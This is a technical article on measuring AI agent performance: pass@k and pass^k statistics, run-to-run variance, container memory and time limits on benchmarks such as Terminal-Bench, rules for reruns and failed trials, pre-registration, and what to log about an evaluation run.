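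Putting the observed success rate directly into the formulas above gives biased results. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.5 and the evaluator runs two trials to estimate pass^2, whose true value is 25%. The observed rate will be 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Squaring these rates gives 37.5% on average, while counting combinations gives the correct 25%. Counting combinations requires at least k trials per item, and more trials make the estimate more precise.

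At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding items in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero gained the most from four extra attempts, at 24.9 points. This brought its pass@5 to about 60%, close to the 63.8% it solved in a single attempt in nano-agent, so many of its failures in R2E-Gym were on items it could solve there some of the time.

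The right measure depends on what happens to the agent's work:

- pass@1 suits a user who asks once and takes what comes, and it is the usual basis for comparing models.
- pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a success cheaply, such as code repairs with thorough tests.
- pass^k suits work where the agent must handle the same request correctly every time and nobody checks, such as applying an airline's refund rules.

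Pass^k measures success on repeats of the *same* item, so it is easy to misapply to a mix of different items. In all three rows of the table, an agent given five different requests drawn at random will get all five right with probability 0.6⁵, or 8%. A high pass^5 means that the failures fall on the same requests each time, which makes them easier to find and fix, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to get a set of different requests all right.

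### Fifty-two attempts at one task

A company that gives an agent a single job can't average over 500 items. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this case by running coding agents 584 times on one task. The agent receives working code that trains a model to predict which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it can run 40 experiments to improve the code. The score is the AUC, the probability that the finished model ranks a late flight above an on-time one. It is measured on a million flights the agent never sees. Guessing would score 0.5, and the starting code scores 0.7148.

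The main part of the study paired each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash), and ran each of the six pairings on the task 52 times. With ten rule-breaking attempts excluded, the pairings' mean scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the spread between the highest and lowest means.

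Comparing scaffolds on a few attempts was therefore unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took every possible set of three attempts from two scaffolds with the same model, the scaffold with the lower 52-attempt mean scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. The 52-attempt means differed by at most 0.0053, while the difference between two three-attempt averages has a standard error of about 0.0087.

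When the gap is this small, choosing the wrong scaffold lowers quality only slightly. All the pairings improved on the starting code by much more than they differed from one another. Comparing only a few runs can also mislead a buyer about the choice of model, which matters more. In another 156 attempts at the task with the same three scaffolds, the larger GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher than GLM-5.3 Flash and cost about fifteen times as much at list prices. A buyer who tried each model once would have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller one score higher.

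Repeated attempts are more useful for getting a good result than for ranking agents. With GLM-5.3 Flash, the median score was 0.7385 for one attempt and 0.7473 for the best of three, compared with 0.7482 for one attempt with GLM-5.3. Three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash were nearly as good as one with GLM-5.3, at roughly a fifth of the list price. This works because the team can pick the best attempt using a separate set of labelled flights, and scores on that set ranked the attempts in almost the same order as scores on the hidden flights.

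These effect sizes are specific to one task and one dataset. On flights from the following year, the agents' improvements shrank by about two thirds. The standard deviation within a pairing fell to 0.0060 and the spread between pairings fell to 0.0021, so ranking the agents from a few attempts would still have been unreliable.

### An agent that hardly varied

GPT-6 Astra's results on computer tasks look very different. In the five-run test by Aggarwal and colleagues, 42 of the 50 tasks received full credit in every run, two received it in four runs, and six never did. Counting only full credit as a pass, pass@1 is 87.2%, pass@5 is 88.0% and pass^5 is 84%. More attempts would hardly help, because nearly all of the agent's failures are on the same six tasks.

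The agent still completed the same task in different ways. All five attempts at cleaning up a list of film titles in a spreadsheet received full credit. In one attempt, the agent entered separate formulas for successive rows and needed seven batches of actions and 97 seconds. In another, it selected the whole column, entered one formula and finished in two batches and 40 seconds.

### Why some configurations vary more than others

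Much of the contrast between these studies comes from the number of items and how close each one is to the limit of the model's ability. The result of a trial on an item with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the model solves the item half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and to about 0.01 at 0.99. For a run of N items with independent trials:

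run-to-run standard deviation = √(average of p(1 − p) / N)

On 500 items, the three models in the table above would have standard deviations of 0, 1.7 and 2.2 points, although all three score 60% on average. The values of 0.7 to 1.8 on the coding items fall within that range. GPT-6 Astra's score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on 50 tasks. That corresponds to about 0.6 points on 500 similar tasks, which is lower than for any of the twelve coding configurations. The flight task is a single item, so its variation is not averaged with that of other items. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would have a standard deviation of only about 0.001.

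The formula can also show when a small spread is probably luck. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding scaffold, reports six GPT-4 runs on the 300 items of SWE-bench Lite. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. But results on individual items varied a lot between runs, since pass@6 was 32.7%, nearly twice the average score.

The average of p(1 − p) equals pass@2 minus pass@1, which was 5.9 points here. The expected standard deviation is therefore √(0.059 / 300), or 1.4 points, almost three times the reported one. With only six runs, the scores could have been close together by chance, so 1.4 points is the better estimate for planning a similar test.

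Scores tend to vary most between runs when a model can solve many of the items but not reliably. A stronger model solves more items nearly every time, which reduces variation, but a very weak model is also consistent because it nearly always fails. A stronger model therefore doesn't always vary less than a weaker one. In the coding study, Qwen3-32B in nano-agent had the lowest standard deviation and solved only 16.4% of the items.

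Longer trials probably vary more, although the evidence is thin. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications and the least on simple operations in one. It attributes this to the larger number of decisions, which gives an early difference more chances to grow. The Django example fits this explanation, and GPT-6 Astra's tasks were short, averaging about six batches of actions. But long tasks are usually harder too, and if a task is so hard that the model always fails, extra length adds no variation to a pass/fail score. A long trial also gives the agent more time to recover from a mistake. Separating these effects would require tasks of equal difficulty and different length.

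The scoring rule also affects how much scores vary. Suppose a task has 28 checks, and the agent meets 27 of them in one trial and 28 in the next. The pass/fail score rises from 0 to 100%, while the partial-credit score rises by less than 4 points. Partial credit can also show variation that pass/fail scoring misses. If the agent meets 5 checks in one trial and 20 in another, it fails both, but a user would have much less left to do after the second.

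A scorer can add variation, especially if it is an LLM judge. On the flight task, rerunning the same finished code changed its score by only about 0.0002 in the cases Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked, so nearly all the variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote. Attempts that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 within pairings. That doesn't prove that forcing an agent to use more computing time would help, since an agent whose experiments are going well may choose longer-running ones.

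Repeated runs of a single configuration don't capture every source of uncertainty. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the runtime and the judge among the choices that can change how agents rank. Repeating a run a hundred times with the same judge gives a precise measurement of the score but doesn't show whether another judge would rank the agents differently.

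### Measuring consistency separately

Two agents with the same average score can need different handling. If an agent always fails on requests about group bookings, its owner can send those to a person, but no such rule will help if it fails on a different tenth of its requests each day. An inconsistent agent could also give opposite answers to two customers in identical circumstances. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five and denies it in the other two.

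They propose measuring consistency separately from average success. Their *outcome consistency* takes the share p̂ of successful trials on each item and averages (2p̂ − 1)² over the items. An item that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and one it solves half the time counts as 0. With enough trials, the three models in the earlier table would score 1, 0.40 and 0.04. Further measures compare the agent's actions, the order of those actions and the resources used. (The conference version of the paper corrects an error in the preprint's calculation of outcome consistency.)

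This measure depends on the number of trials. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each item should score 0, but random variation will make some items look more consistent than they are, so the agent will score about 0.2 with five trials per item and 0.1 with ten. Scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same number of trials.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files, and their version of τ-bench has 26 airline service requests. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. Agents chose similar kinds of actions in each trial but varied the order. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but an overall reliability score improved only slightly. That score also covers how agents handle rephrased instructions and technical faults,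 and how well they judge their own success.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. On GAIA, consistency rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell for others, although the researchers had expected it to be lowest at medium difficulty. The rise is probably because a model that can't solve the hard tasks fails them every time. High consistency is therefore desirable only when the success rate is also high.

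One objection to measuring consistency separately is that better models will make it unnecessary, since a model that solves every task is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep making harder ones. Their formula suggests both sides are partly right. When a model's average success rate is 60%, its outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot of information. At 95%, it can't be lower than 0.81. The measure is less independent of accuracy than the paper claims, and it matters most for models with middling success rates.

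GPT-6 Astra's computer-use results fit this, but they come from a different benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than all 15 models. Each model's consistency figure on the τ-bench sample is also based on only 130 trials, too few to detect small improvements.

An agent needs to be more consistent when nobody checks its work. One that succeeds 90% of the time can be a good coding assistant, because a programmer can reject its bad suggestions, but it could do damage if it changed customers' bookings unsupervised. Variation is helpful in brainstorming, where an assistant that gave the same ideas every time would soon be of little use.

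Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by members of the same research group, asks NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement and to have evaluators report the variation on each item alongside the average. NIST's draft lists the number of trials per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty.

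## Computing resources, failed attempts and reruns

Some agent trials fail for reasons other than a wrong solution. An agent that installs software and runs tests may use up its memory or time, a provider's server may stop responding, or the scorer may crash. The evaluator must decide which of these failures to count against the model, and that choice can change a score by several points.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

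Evaluators usually run each trial in a *container*, an isolated environment that has its own files and programs but shares a physical machine with other containers. Two settings control a container's memory. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount the machine reserves for the container. The *kill limit* is the memory use at which the system shuts the container down, whatever the agent is doing.

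Suppose a benchmark specifies 2 GB for an item. If the guarantee is 2 GB and the kill limit is 6 GB, an agent whose tests briefly need 2.3 GB can use spare memory on the machine. If both settings are 2 GB, the same spike ends the trial. An evaluator could truthfully report "2 GB" in either case.

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic had guaranteed each container the resources the benchmark specified and killed any container that exceeded them, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the specification temporarily.

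### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, and kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. It reports these results for three of the settings:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The exact specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, which chance could explain |
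| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the specification, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Anthropic concludes that most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway, because the agents were not heading toward a correct solution when they ran out of memory. The scores alone don't establish this. Errors fell by 3.7 points, so we would also expect a gain of about 2 points if half of the rescued trials had succeeded.

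Beyond three times the specification, the extra resources made the test easier. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so most of the gain must have come from trials that hadn't been crashing. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start resource-heavy processes and run memory-intensive tests.

One task, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of Python data science packages, which works with generous memory but exhausts a tight limit before the agent writes any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit at which the run is killed therefore affects which approach succeeds.

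Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, presumably because its tasks need less memory. On 227 problems with ten trials each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Other Claude models showed the same pattern to different degrees, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. It also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because servers were slower at busy times, and suggests spreading runs over different times of day and several days.

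Anthropic advises treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism unless the resource settings are documented and match.

### Choosing a floor and a ceiling

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the computing resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the task is killed. It recommends setting the two so that scores at the guaranteed level and at the limit differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specified resources met this test and removed about two thirds of the infrastructure errors.

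This test needs enough trials, because almost any two settings will look indistinguishable in a small experiment. With 89 tasks and a typical variance of 0.1 per task, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1 / 89), or 4.7 points, so even the 6-point effect of removing the cap could be mistaken for noise. With ten runs at each setting, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.5 points.

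The floor also needs to be high enough for the task to be possible. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that task authors set the resources in Terminal-Bench 2.0 based on their own use, sometimes too low. For version 2.1, the team raised those that were too low to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the scorer needed, or to a value close to the original where that was enough.

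Time limits can distort a comparison in the same way. On version 2.1, more than half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% in Claude Code, although the scaffolds ran different models. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Much of this apparent advantage came from Codex being faster. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit to as much as 32 times the original, most of the gap disappeared. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

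Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample headroom, then looked for a reasonable setting that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The new version also has more processing power and memory, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers. Some tasks in version 3.0 had been failing because their budgets were too small.

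The eight-hour limit is looser than Anthropic advised, which was to keep some meaningful pressure on resources. It makes timeouts a minor source of noise, but a fast agent and a slow one can now get the same score. In their leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a buyer would need to see the cost alongside the score. Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. Most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and responses that exceeded the output limit.

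### Rules for failed trials

Evaluators should rerun a trial when its failure had nothing to do with what the model did, and count it when the model's own actions caused the failure. These rules suit most evaluations of ability:

| What happened | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Server error before the model acts | Rerun | The trial contains no evidence about the model |
| Container killed by the agent's own memory use | Count as a failure, if the limit left reasonable headroom | The agent chose a method that didn't fit the machine |
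| Timeout | Score the work the agent left, without a rerun | Finishing in time is part of the test |
| Refusal | Count as a failure and report refusals separately | The user got no result, but the model may have the ability |
| Full context window | Count as a failure | The model and scaffold have to manage the context |
| Scorer crash | Rerun the scorer on the saved work | The model has already finished |
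| Faulty task | Exclude it for every model, or repair it and test every model again | Neither successes nor failures on it are reliable |

A framework can easily record a server error as the agent's action. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tests models as managers in a simulated supply chain. Its software initially treated a failed call to a model as an order of zero and logged a rule violation. In the first round, this affected 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's.

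Luna's calls failed because they hit a limit of 20 requests per minute, and the failures stopped once the software stayed within it. DeepSeek still had seven failures in the second round, each after it used exactly 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without writing an answer. Rate-limit failures call for a rerun. DeepSeek's failures are closer to a full context window, since the model used up its token allowance on ordinary prompts.

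The rule for server errors should also apply to successful trials. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes an outage in the service that interprets what a robot sees. The agent answered that vision was down, and the scorer marked this as a failure. The researchers now treat any trial with such a connection error as inconclusive, whatever its outcome. If they discarded only the failures, successes during an outage would still count and raise the average.

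Restarting trials that are interrupted by an error can bias the results toward short trials, because long trials are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose an outage interrupts 5% of trials in any given hour. A one-hour trial then has a 95% chance of finishing without an interruption, and a ten-hour trial has about a 60% chance. If an agent takes a one-hour route half the time and a ten-hour route the other half, and succeeds only on the short one, its true success rate is 50%. Restarting every interrupted trial until one finishes would raise the measured rate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. Repeating only the failed request or resuming from a saved checkpoint avoids this bias.

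When a task stays unavailable despite repeated attempts, *ThunderSync* (2026) treats the whole evaluation as incomplete. Dropping the task would shrink the denominator and could improve the score.

*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on computer infrastructure, reruns trials that fail during setup but scores every trial once the agent has started. If the agent cuts off its own network connection, for example, it loses the points for the checks that then fail. If the damage stops the scorer from running, the trial gets zero. Rerunning these trials would let an agent get another attempt by breaking its environment.

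There are two exceptions for memory. If other containers used up the machine's memory, the evaluator should rerun the trial. If the reference solution also exceeds the limit, the task is faulty. (Anthropic's "infrastructure errors" include containers killed for exceeding their allocation, so its figures don't separate the agent's choices from problems with the machine.)

Marking every timeout as zero would be too harsh, because an agent may finish the task and then run out of time while checking its work. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, 11.8% of the timed-out trials that the scorer graded passed.

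A slow server can also use up a trial's time limit. Inspect's *working limit*, described in UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, excludes time spent waiting for rate limits and retrying failed requests. AISI recommends setting an ordinary time limit as well, since a trial can run much longer than its working limit.

*Refusals.* A refusal counts as a failure if the evaluation measures how well a model serves customers with legitimate tasks, but as a success if it tests whether the model declines dangerous requests. When the concern is misuse, a model that solves 20% of the tasks and refuses 60% may still be able to do the ones it refused, and an attacker may find a wording that it accepts. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, which makes the remaining tasks a better test of ability but hides a problem that some users will have.

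*Full context windows.* A scaffold's settings can cause a model to run out of context. Terminus-2 summarises the conversation when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain. With Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, the summary sometimes came too late to leave room for another turn, so Buchanan and colleagues raised the threshold to about 131,000 tokens. Raising the threshold is ordinary elicitation, but an evaluator who makes such a change should repeat all of that model's trials, because rerunning only the failures would give the model extra chances.

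*Scorer failures.* According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's standard scorers mark the tested model's answer as incorrect if they can't find it in the required format. If an LLM judge writes an unreadable verdict, the trial stays unscored and is left out of the average. Excluding these trials is reasonable only if the judge fails equally often on good and bad answers. Evaluators can check this by scoring the saved answers again.

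Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. Between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, the average success rate on polyglot-c-py, a programming task, rose from 5% to 80% after the team repaired its tests. The rate on overfull-hbox, a document-formatting task, fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old scorer had accepted wrong answers. An evaluator who investigates only the failures would miss this second kind of fault.

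### How exclusions and reruns change a score

Suppose a model attempts 100 items, solves 50 and loses 6 to errors.

| Treatment of the 6 errors | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Exclude them | 50 / 94 | 53.2% |
| Rerun them, with 10% succeeding | 50.6 / 100 | 50.6% |

Excluding the errors assumes that the model would have solved the lost items as often as the others. This is plausible when the errors come from a random outage, but less so when they come from memory-intensive tasks that the model usually fails. In that case, exclusion overstates the score, by 2.6 points in this example.

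If reruns are impossible, the evaluator can report the range from 50% (if all six would have failed) to 56% (if all six would have succeeded). A high error rate makes this range too wide to be useful. Buchanan and colleagues had to filter out about 27% of trials as infrastructure errors in one analysis. If errors remove 27 of 100 items and the model solves half of the rest, its score could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%.

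Selective reruns can bias a score even when each rerun is valid by itself. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items, and an evaluator reruns a fifth of the failures. On average, 50 trials fail, the evaluator reruns 10 of them, and 5 succeed. The score rises from 50% to 55%, although the model is no better. If the evaluator had also rerun a fifth of the successes, 5 of those 10 successes would have become failures on average, and the score would have stayed at 50%.

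An honest evaluator can make this mistake by reading only the failed transcripts. If the server was slow during a fifth of all trials, the evaluator will find a seemingly good reason to rerun a fifth of the failures, and won't look for slow responses in the successful trials.

If p is the model's chance of solving an item, the average inflation is:

share of failures rerun × average of p(1 − p)

The second factor was 5.9 points in the early GPT-4 tests of SWE-agent, so rerunning a fifth of the failures there would have added about 1.2 points to the score. Reruns don't inflate the score on items that the model always solves or never solves. Rerunning every failure once turns pass@1 into pass@2, which is 75% in the example with 100 items.

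This is why *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) retries only infrastructure failures and never a poor or missing answer from a healthy environment. It also reports results with and without the retries, so readers can see how much difference the retries made.

### Automatic retries in evaluation frameworks

Frameworks can retry failures without asking the evaluator. Inspect does this at three levels, with these defaults when it runs a group of evaluations, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*:

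| What Inspect repeats | Default |
|---|---|
| A failed request to the model | No limit on retries |
| A trial that ended in an error | No retries |
| An evaluation that failed | Up to 10 retry attempts |

Retrying a request after a network fault carries little risk because the agent continues from the same point, but retrying a whole trial restarts the agent. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that this can shift the results if the error comes from a bug in the agent that only certain inputs trigger, since the agent then gets more chances on those inputs. AISI advises checking afterwards whether the results of retried trials differ significantly from the others.

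Retrying a failed evaluation can have the same effect. Inspect keeps the trials that finished and repeats only those that failed or stopped early. If an agent sometimes crashes after making a mistake, each retry gives it another chance to avoid that mistake.

Error settings can also change the denominator of a score. By default, an Inspect evaluation stops at the first trial error, but evaluators can let it continue. Suppose it runs four trials: one correct, one incorrect, one that crashed while the agent was working, and one with an unreadable verdict from the judge. Inspect excludes the last two and reports 50%. If the evaluator turns on the option to score crashed trials and the unfinished work is wrong, the score becomes one in three, or 33%.

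Inspect normally scores whatever the agent produced before or after a refusal, but one option treats refusals as errors. An evaluator who uses that option should make sure Inspect doesn't retry refusals as if they were network faults.

Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, does not retry failed trials by default. If an evaluator enables retries, Harbor still doesn't, by default, retry trials that failed because of an agent timeout, a scorer timeout or unreadable scorer output.

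Few frameworks make the number of failures easy to see. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation code. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped trials alongside the main score. The most common practice was to drop failures without showing a count. Inspect records the original errors when it retries a trial, but its command for running groups of evaluations deletes the log files of failed attempts after retries by default. Anyone who wants to count discarded attempts later should turn this off before starting.

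### When a bug fix means testing every model again

Repairing tasks can change some agents' scores more than others'. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, which differ in 28 repaired tasks. The agents ranked similarly on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than expected from the general trend and rose three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable helped strong agents most.

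Individual scores changed by up to 12 points between the original and repaired versions, so no fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones. If an evaluator compares a new model's score on the repaired version with a rival's old score, the repairs may account for the whole gap.

Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show how much work a change requires:

- A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means running the agents again. New tasks, prompts, tools or resource limits have this effect, because they may change what an agent does.
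- A change in the second number means scoring the saved work again. A repair to an overly strict scorer belongs here.
- A change in the third number lets evaluators keep existing results. Corrections to documentation are an example.

Under this scheme, version 2.1 would have needed a new first number, since it changed instructions and resources as well as tests. Rescoring old work is much cheaper than rerunning the agents, but it is only possible if the evaluator saved the files or other final state that the scorer examines. Harbor can create newly graded trials from earlier ones.

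When a repair affects only a few tasks, an evaluator can save money by rerunning those tasks for every model and keeping the other results. This doesn't work if the change affects the whole environment. The AI company Z.ai changed all 89 task environments in Terminal-Bench 2.0 so that they would run properly in Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues report that these changes alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%.

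### Registering the rules before the results

It is best to decide what counts as an infrastructure failure before anyone knows which decision would raise the score. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a six-phase protocol for this: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, evaluators *pre-register* their plan by submitting it to a time-stamped repository, where they can keep it private or share it with reviewers. They then run pilot tests and collect the full data. The final report has to explain every departure from the plan.

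Suppose an evaluator publishes a plan to rerun any trial with a server error up to three times, whatever its outcome, and to count timeouts as failures. The final report lists 14 reruns, 11 after server errors and 3 after timeouts. A reader can see that the three reruns after timeouts broke the rule and ask for the score with those timeouts counted as failures. If the evaluator had published no plan and described all 14 as "infrastructure reruns", the reader would have had no reason to object.

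The rules need to be specific enough to check, as in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026). When the test setup determined a trial's outcome, the researchers repeated the trial on a clean account with the same configuration and task. They also repeated trials in which a host other than the intended one had served some of the model's responses, and recorded each rerun beside the original. Some of their email tasks contain a hazard that appears only after the agent writes to someone. If the agent never writes, they count that as a separate outcome, not an environment fault.

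Pre-registration can't stop someone from running the evaluation first and registering a convenient plan later. Carro and colleagues suggest that review makes this harder, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that can't be applied to a finished evaluation. Readers also need a complete record of attempts, since they can't tell from a plan whether the evaluator left a rerun out of the report.

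Carro and colleagues consider the full protocol unsuitable for very short projects, purely exploratory work and routine evaluations with established methods. A team that runs the same benchmark every week could instead use one dated set of rerun rules each time.

Some failures will still be unexpected, like the robot agent's vision outage. The protocol allows evaluators to change the plan as long as they explain the changes. An evaluator who adds a new rerun rule should also apply it to every earlier trial with the same fault, including the successful ones, and report the score under both the old and new rules.

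## What to record and publish about a run

Readers can check whether an evaluator followed the rerun rules only if the evaluator recorded every attempt. They can check the prompts, token budget, provider and memory limits only if those were recorded too. Most of this takes seconds to save during a run but may be impossible to recover after the provider changes its service or the evaluator changes the code.

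### The fields and the questions they answer

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and of any LLM judge, along with the model version, provider, settings and code commit (a saved snapshot of the code with its own identifier). The table adds the other fields that mattered in the experiments described so far, each with a question that nobody can answer without it.

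| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Did the developer update the model between two runs? |
| Provider | Could a compressed or faulty copy of the model explain the score? |
| Date and time | Did the run overlap with an outage or a change at the provider? |
| Code commit and software packages | Which version of the scaffold produced the score? |
| Item version and list of items | Did both evaluators use the same items, before or after repairs? |
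| Full prompts | Did the model receive the instruction it seems to have ignored? |
| Tools | Could the model have run its own tests or searched the internet? |
| Inference settings | Did both models run at the same reasoning effort? |
| Token, time and turn limits | Did the model give up, or did the framework stop it? |
| Hardware and memory limits | Would the same method have worked on a larger machine? |
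| Transcript of every trial | How did the model reach its answer? |
| Score of every trial | Do two runs fail on the same items? |
| Final files or other end state | What would a repaired scorer make of the same work? |
| Judge's version, inputs and outputs | Would another judge have reached the same verdict? |
| Errors and exclusions | How many trials does the percentage refer to? |
| Retries | How many chances did the model get at each item? |
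| Tokens and cost | Would the ranking hold at equal cost? |
| Purpose of the run | Is this the final result or a tuning experiment? |
| Links to earlier runs | How many configurations did the evaluator try first? |

People often leave out the last two because they seem obvious at the time. The International Network recommends tagging each log as a debugging, development or final run, and noting how the runs relate to each other. Without tags, the log of a tuning experiment looks just like the log of the final run.

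The judge's inputs are also easy to overlook. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend saving the judge's input, marking instructions and decision with each submission (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). If the software passes only the end of a long answer to the judge, the judge may reject a correct answer because part of it is missing. The model's transcript alone wouldn't show this.

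Settings that the evaluator didn't choose need an entry too. "Temperature: not set" is more useful than a blank, which could mean that the evaluator used the default or forgot to write the value down.

### Tracing a 4-point discrepancy

Suppose two evaluators test the same model, Corvid 3, on WebRepair, a set of 200 website faults (both names are invented). Each runs five trials per fault. The middle column is the first evaluator's record, and the right column shows how the second evaluator's differs.

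| Field | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Final run | Final run |
| Earlier runs | 2 for debugging, 6 for tuning on other items | 1 for debugging |
| Model version | corvid-3-2026-09-14 | Same |
| Provider | Developer's own service | Same |
| Dates | 5–6 October 2026 | 9–10 November 2026 |
| Code | Commit 7be41c, no uncommitted changes | Same |
| Items | WebRepair 1.2, all 200 | WebRepair 1.3, all 200 |
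| Prompt and tools | Prompt 4; read files, edit files, run tests | Same |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort | Same |
| Limits per trial | 2 million tokens, 1 hour | Same |
| Limit per response | 32,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Container memory | 4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB kill limit | Same |
| Scoring | The benchmark's tests, no LLM judge | Same |
| Server errors | 31, of which 11 succeeded on a rerun of the request and 20 led to exclusion | 24, all counted as failures |
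| Cost | $840 | $790 |
| Saved files | Transcripts, item scores, final code | Same |
| Score | 608 / 980 = 62.0% | 580 / 1,000 = 58.0% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With a typical variance of 0.1 per item, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The records differ in date, item version, response limit and treatment of errors.

The second evaluator can test two of these without running the model again. If they exclude their own 24 errors, as the first evaluator did, their score becomes 580 / 976, or 59.4%, and the gap shrinks to 2.6 points. They can then run the tests from WebRepair 1.3 on the first evaluator's saved code. If these tests are stricter and reject 8 of the 608 repairs, the first evaluator's score falls to 600 / 980, or 61.2%, and the gap shrinks to 1.8 points.

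Chance alone would produce a gap of at least that size about one time in five. But judging from the transcripts, the 16,000-token limit may be the cause. It cut off a response in 34 of the second evaluator's trials, while the first evaluator's log has only 5 cut-off responses. Repeating only the failures would give the model extra chances, so the second evaluator repeats all 1,000 trials with the higher limit and gets 61.0%.

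The scores now differ by 0.2 points. The error rule and the new tests definitely account for 2.2 points of the original gap, since both calculations used saved results. The evidence that the response limit mattered is weaker, because the rise from 59.4% to 61.0% could be luck. Neither record can rule out a change at the provider between October and November.

If the first evaluator had published only "62%, 200 items, five trials each", the second would have had to guess which settings to vary, then pay for a new run to test each guess.

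### How Inspect stores a run

Inspect writes a log file for every evaluation, even one that fails. As UK AISI's *Log Files* explains, the file has a header with the configuration and overall results, followed by a record of each trial. The header lists the model, its settings, the limits, the software packages and the code commit. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the header also records whether the code had uncommitted changes. The log doesn't save those changes, so evaluators who want others to have the exact code should commit everything before the run.

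Each trial's record includes the messages, output, scores, token use, any errors that led to a retry, and any limit that stopped the trial. It also lists any *model fallbacks*, in which a different model took over. Some coding agents switch models when the first one refuses a task on safety grounds. The model name in the header is then wrong for part of the trial.

The log contains three version numbers. Software uses the file format version, currently 2, to determine how to read the file. The task version helps readers judge whether two scores are comparable. The Inspect version matters because default settings can change between releases.

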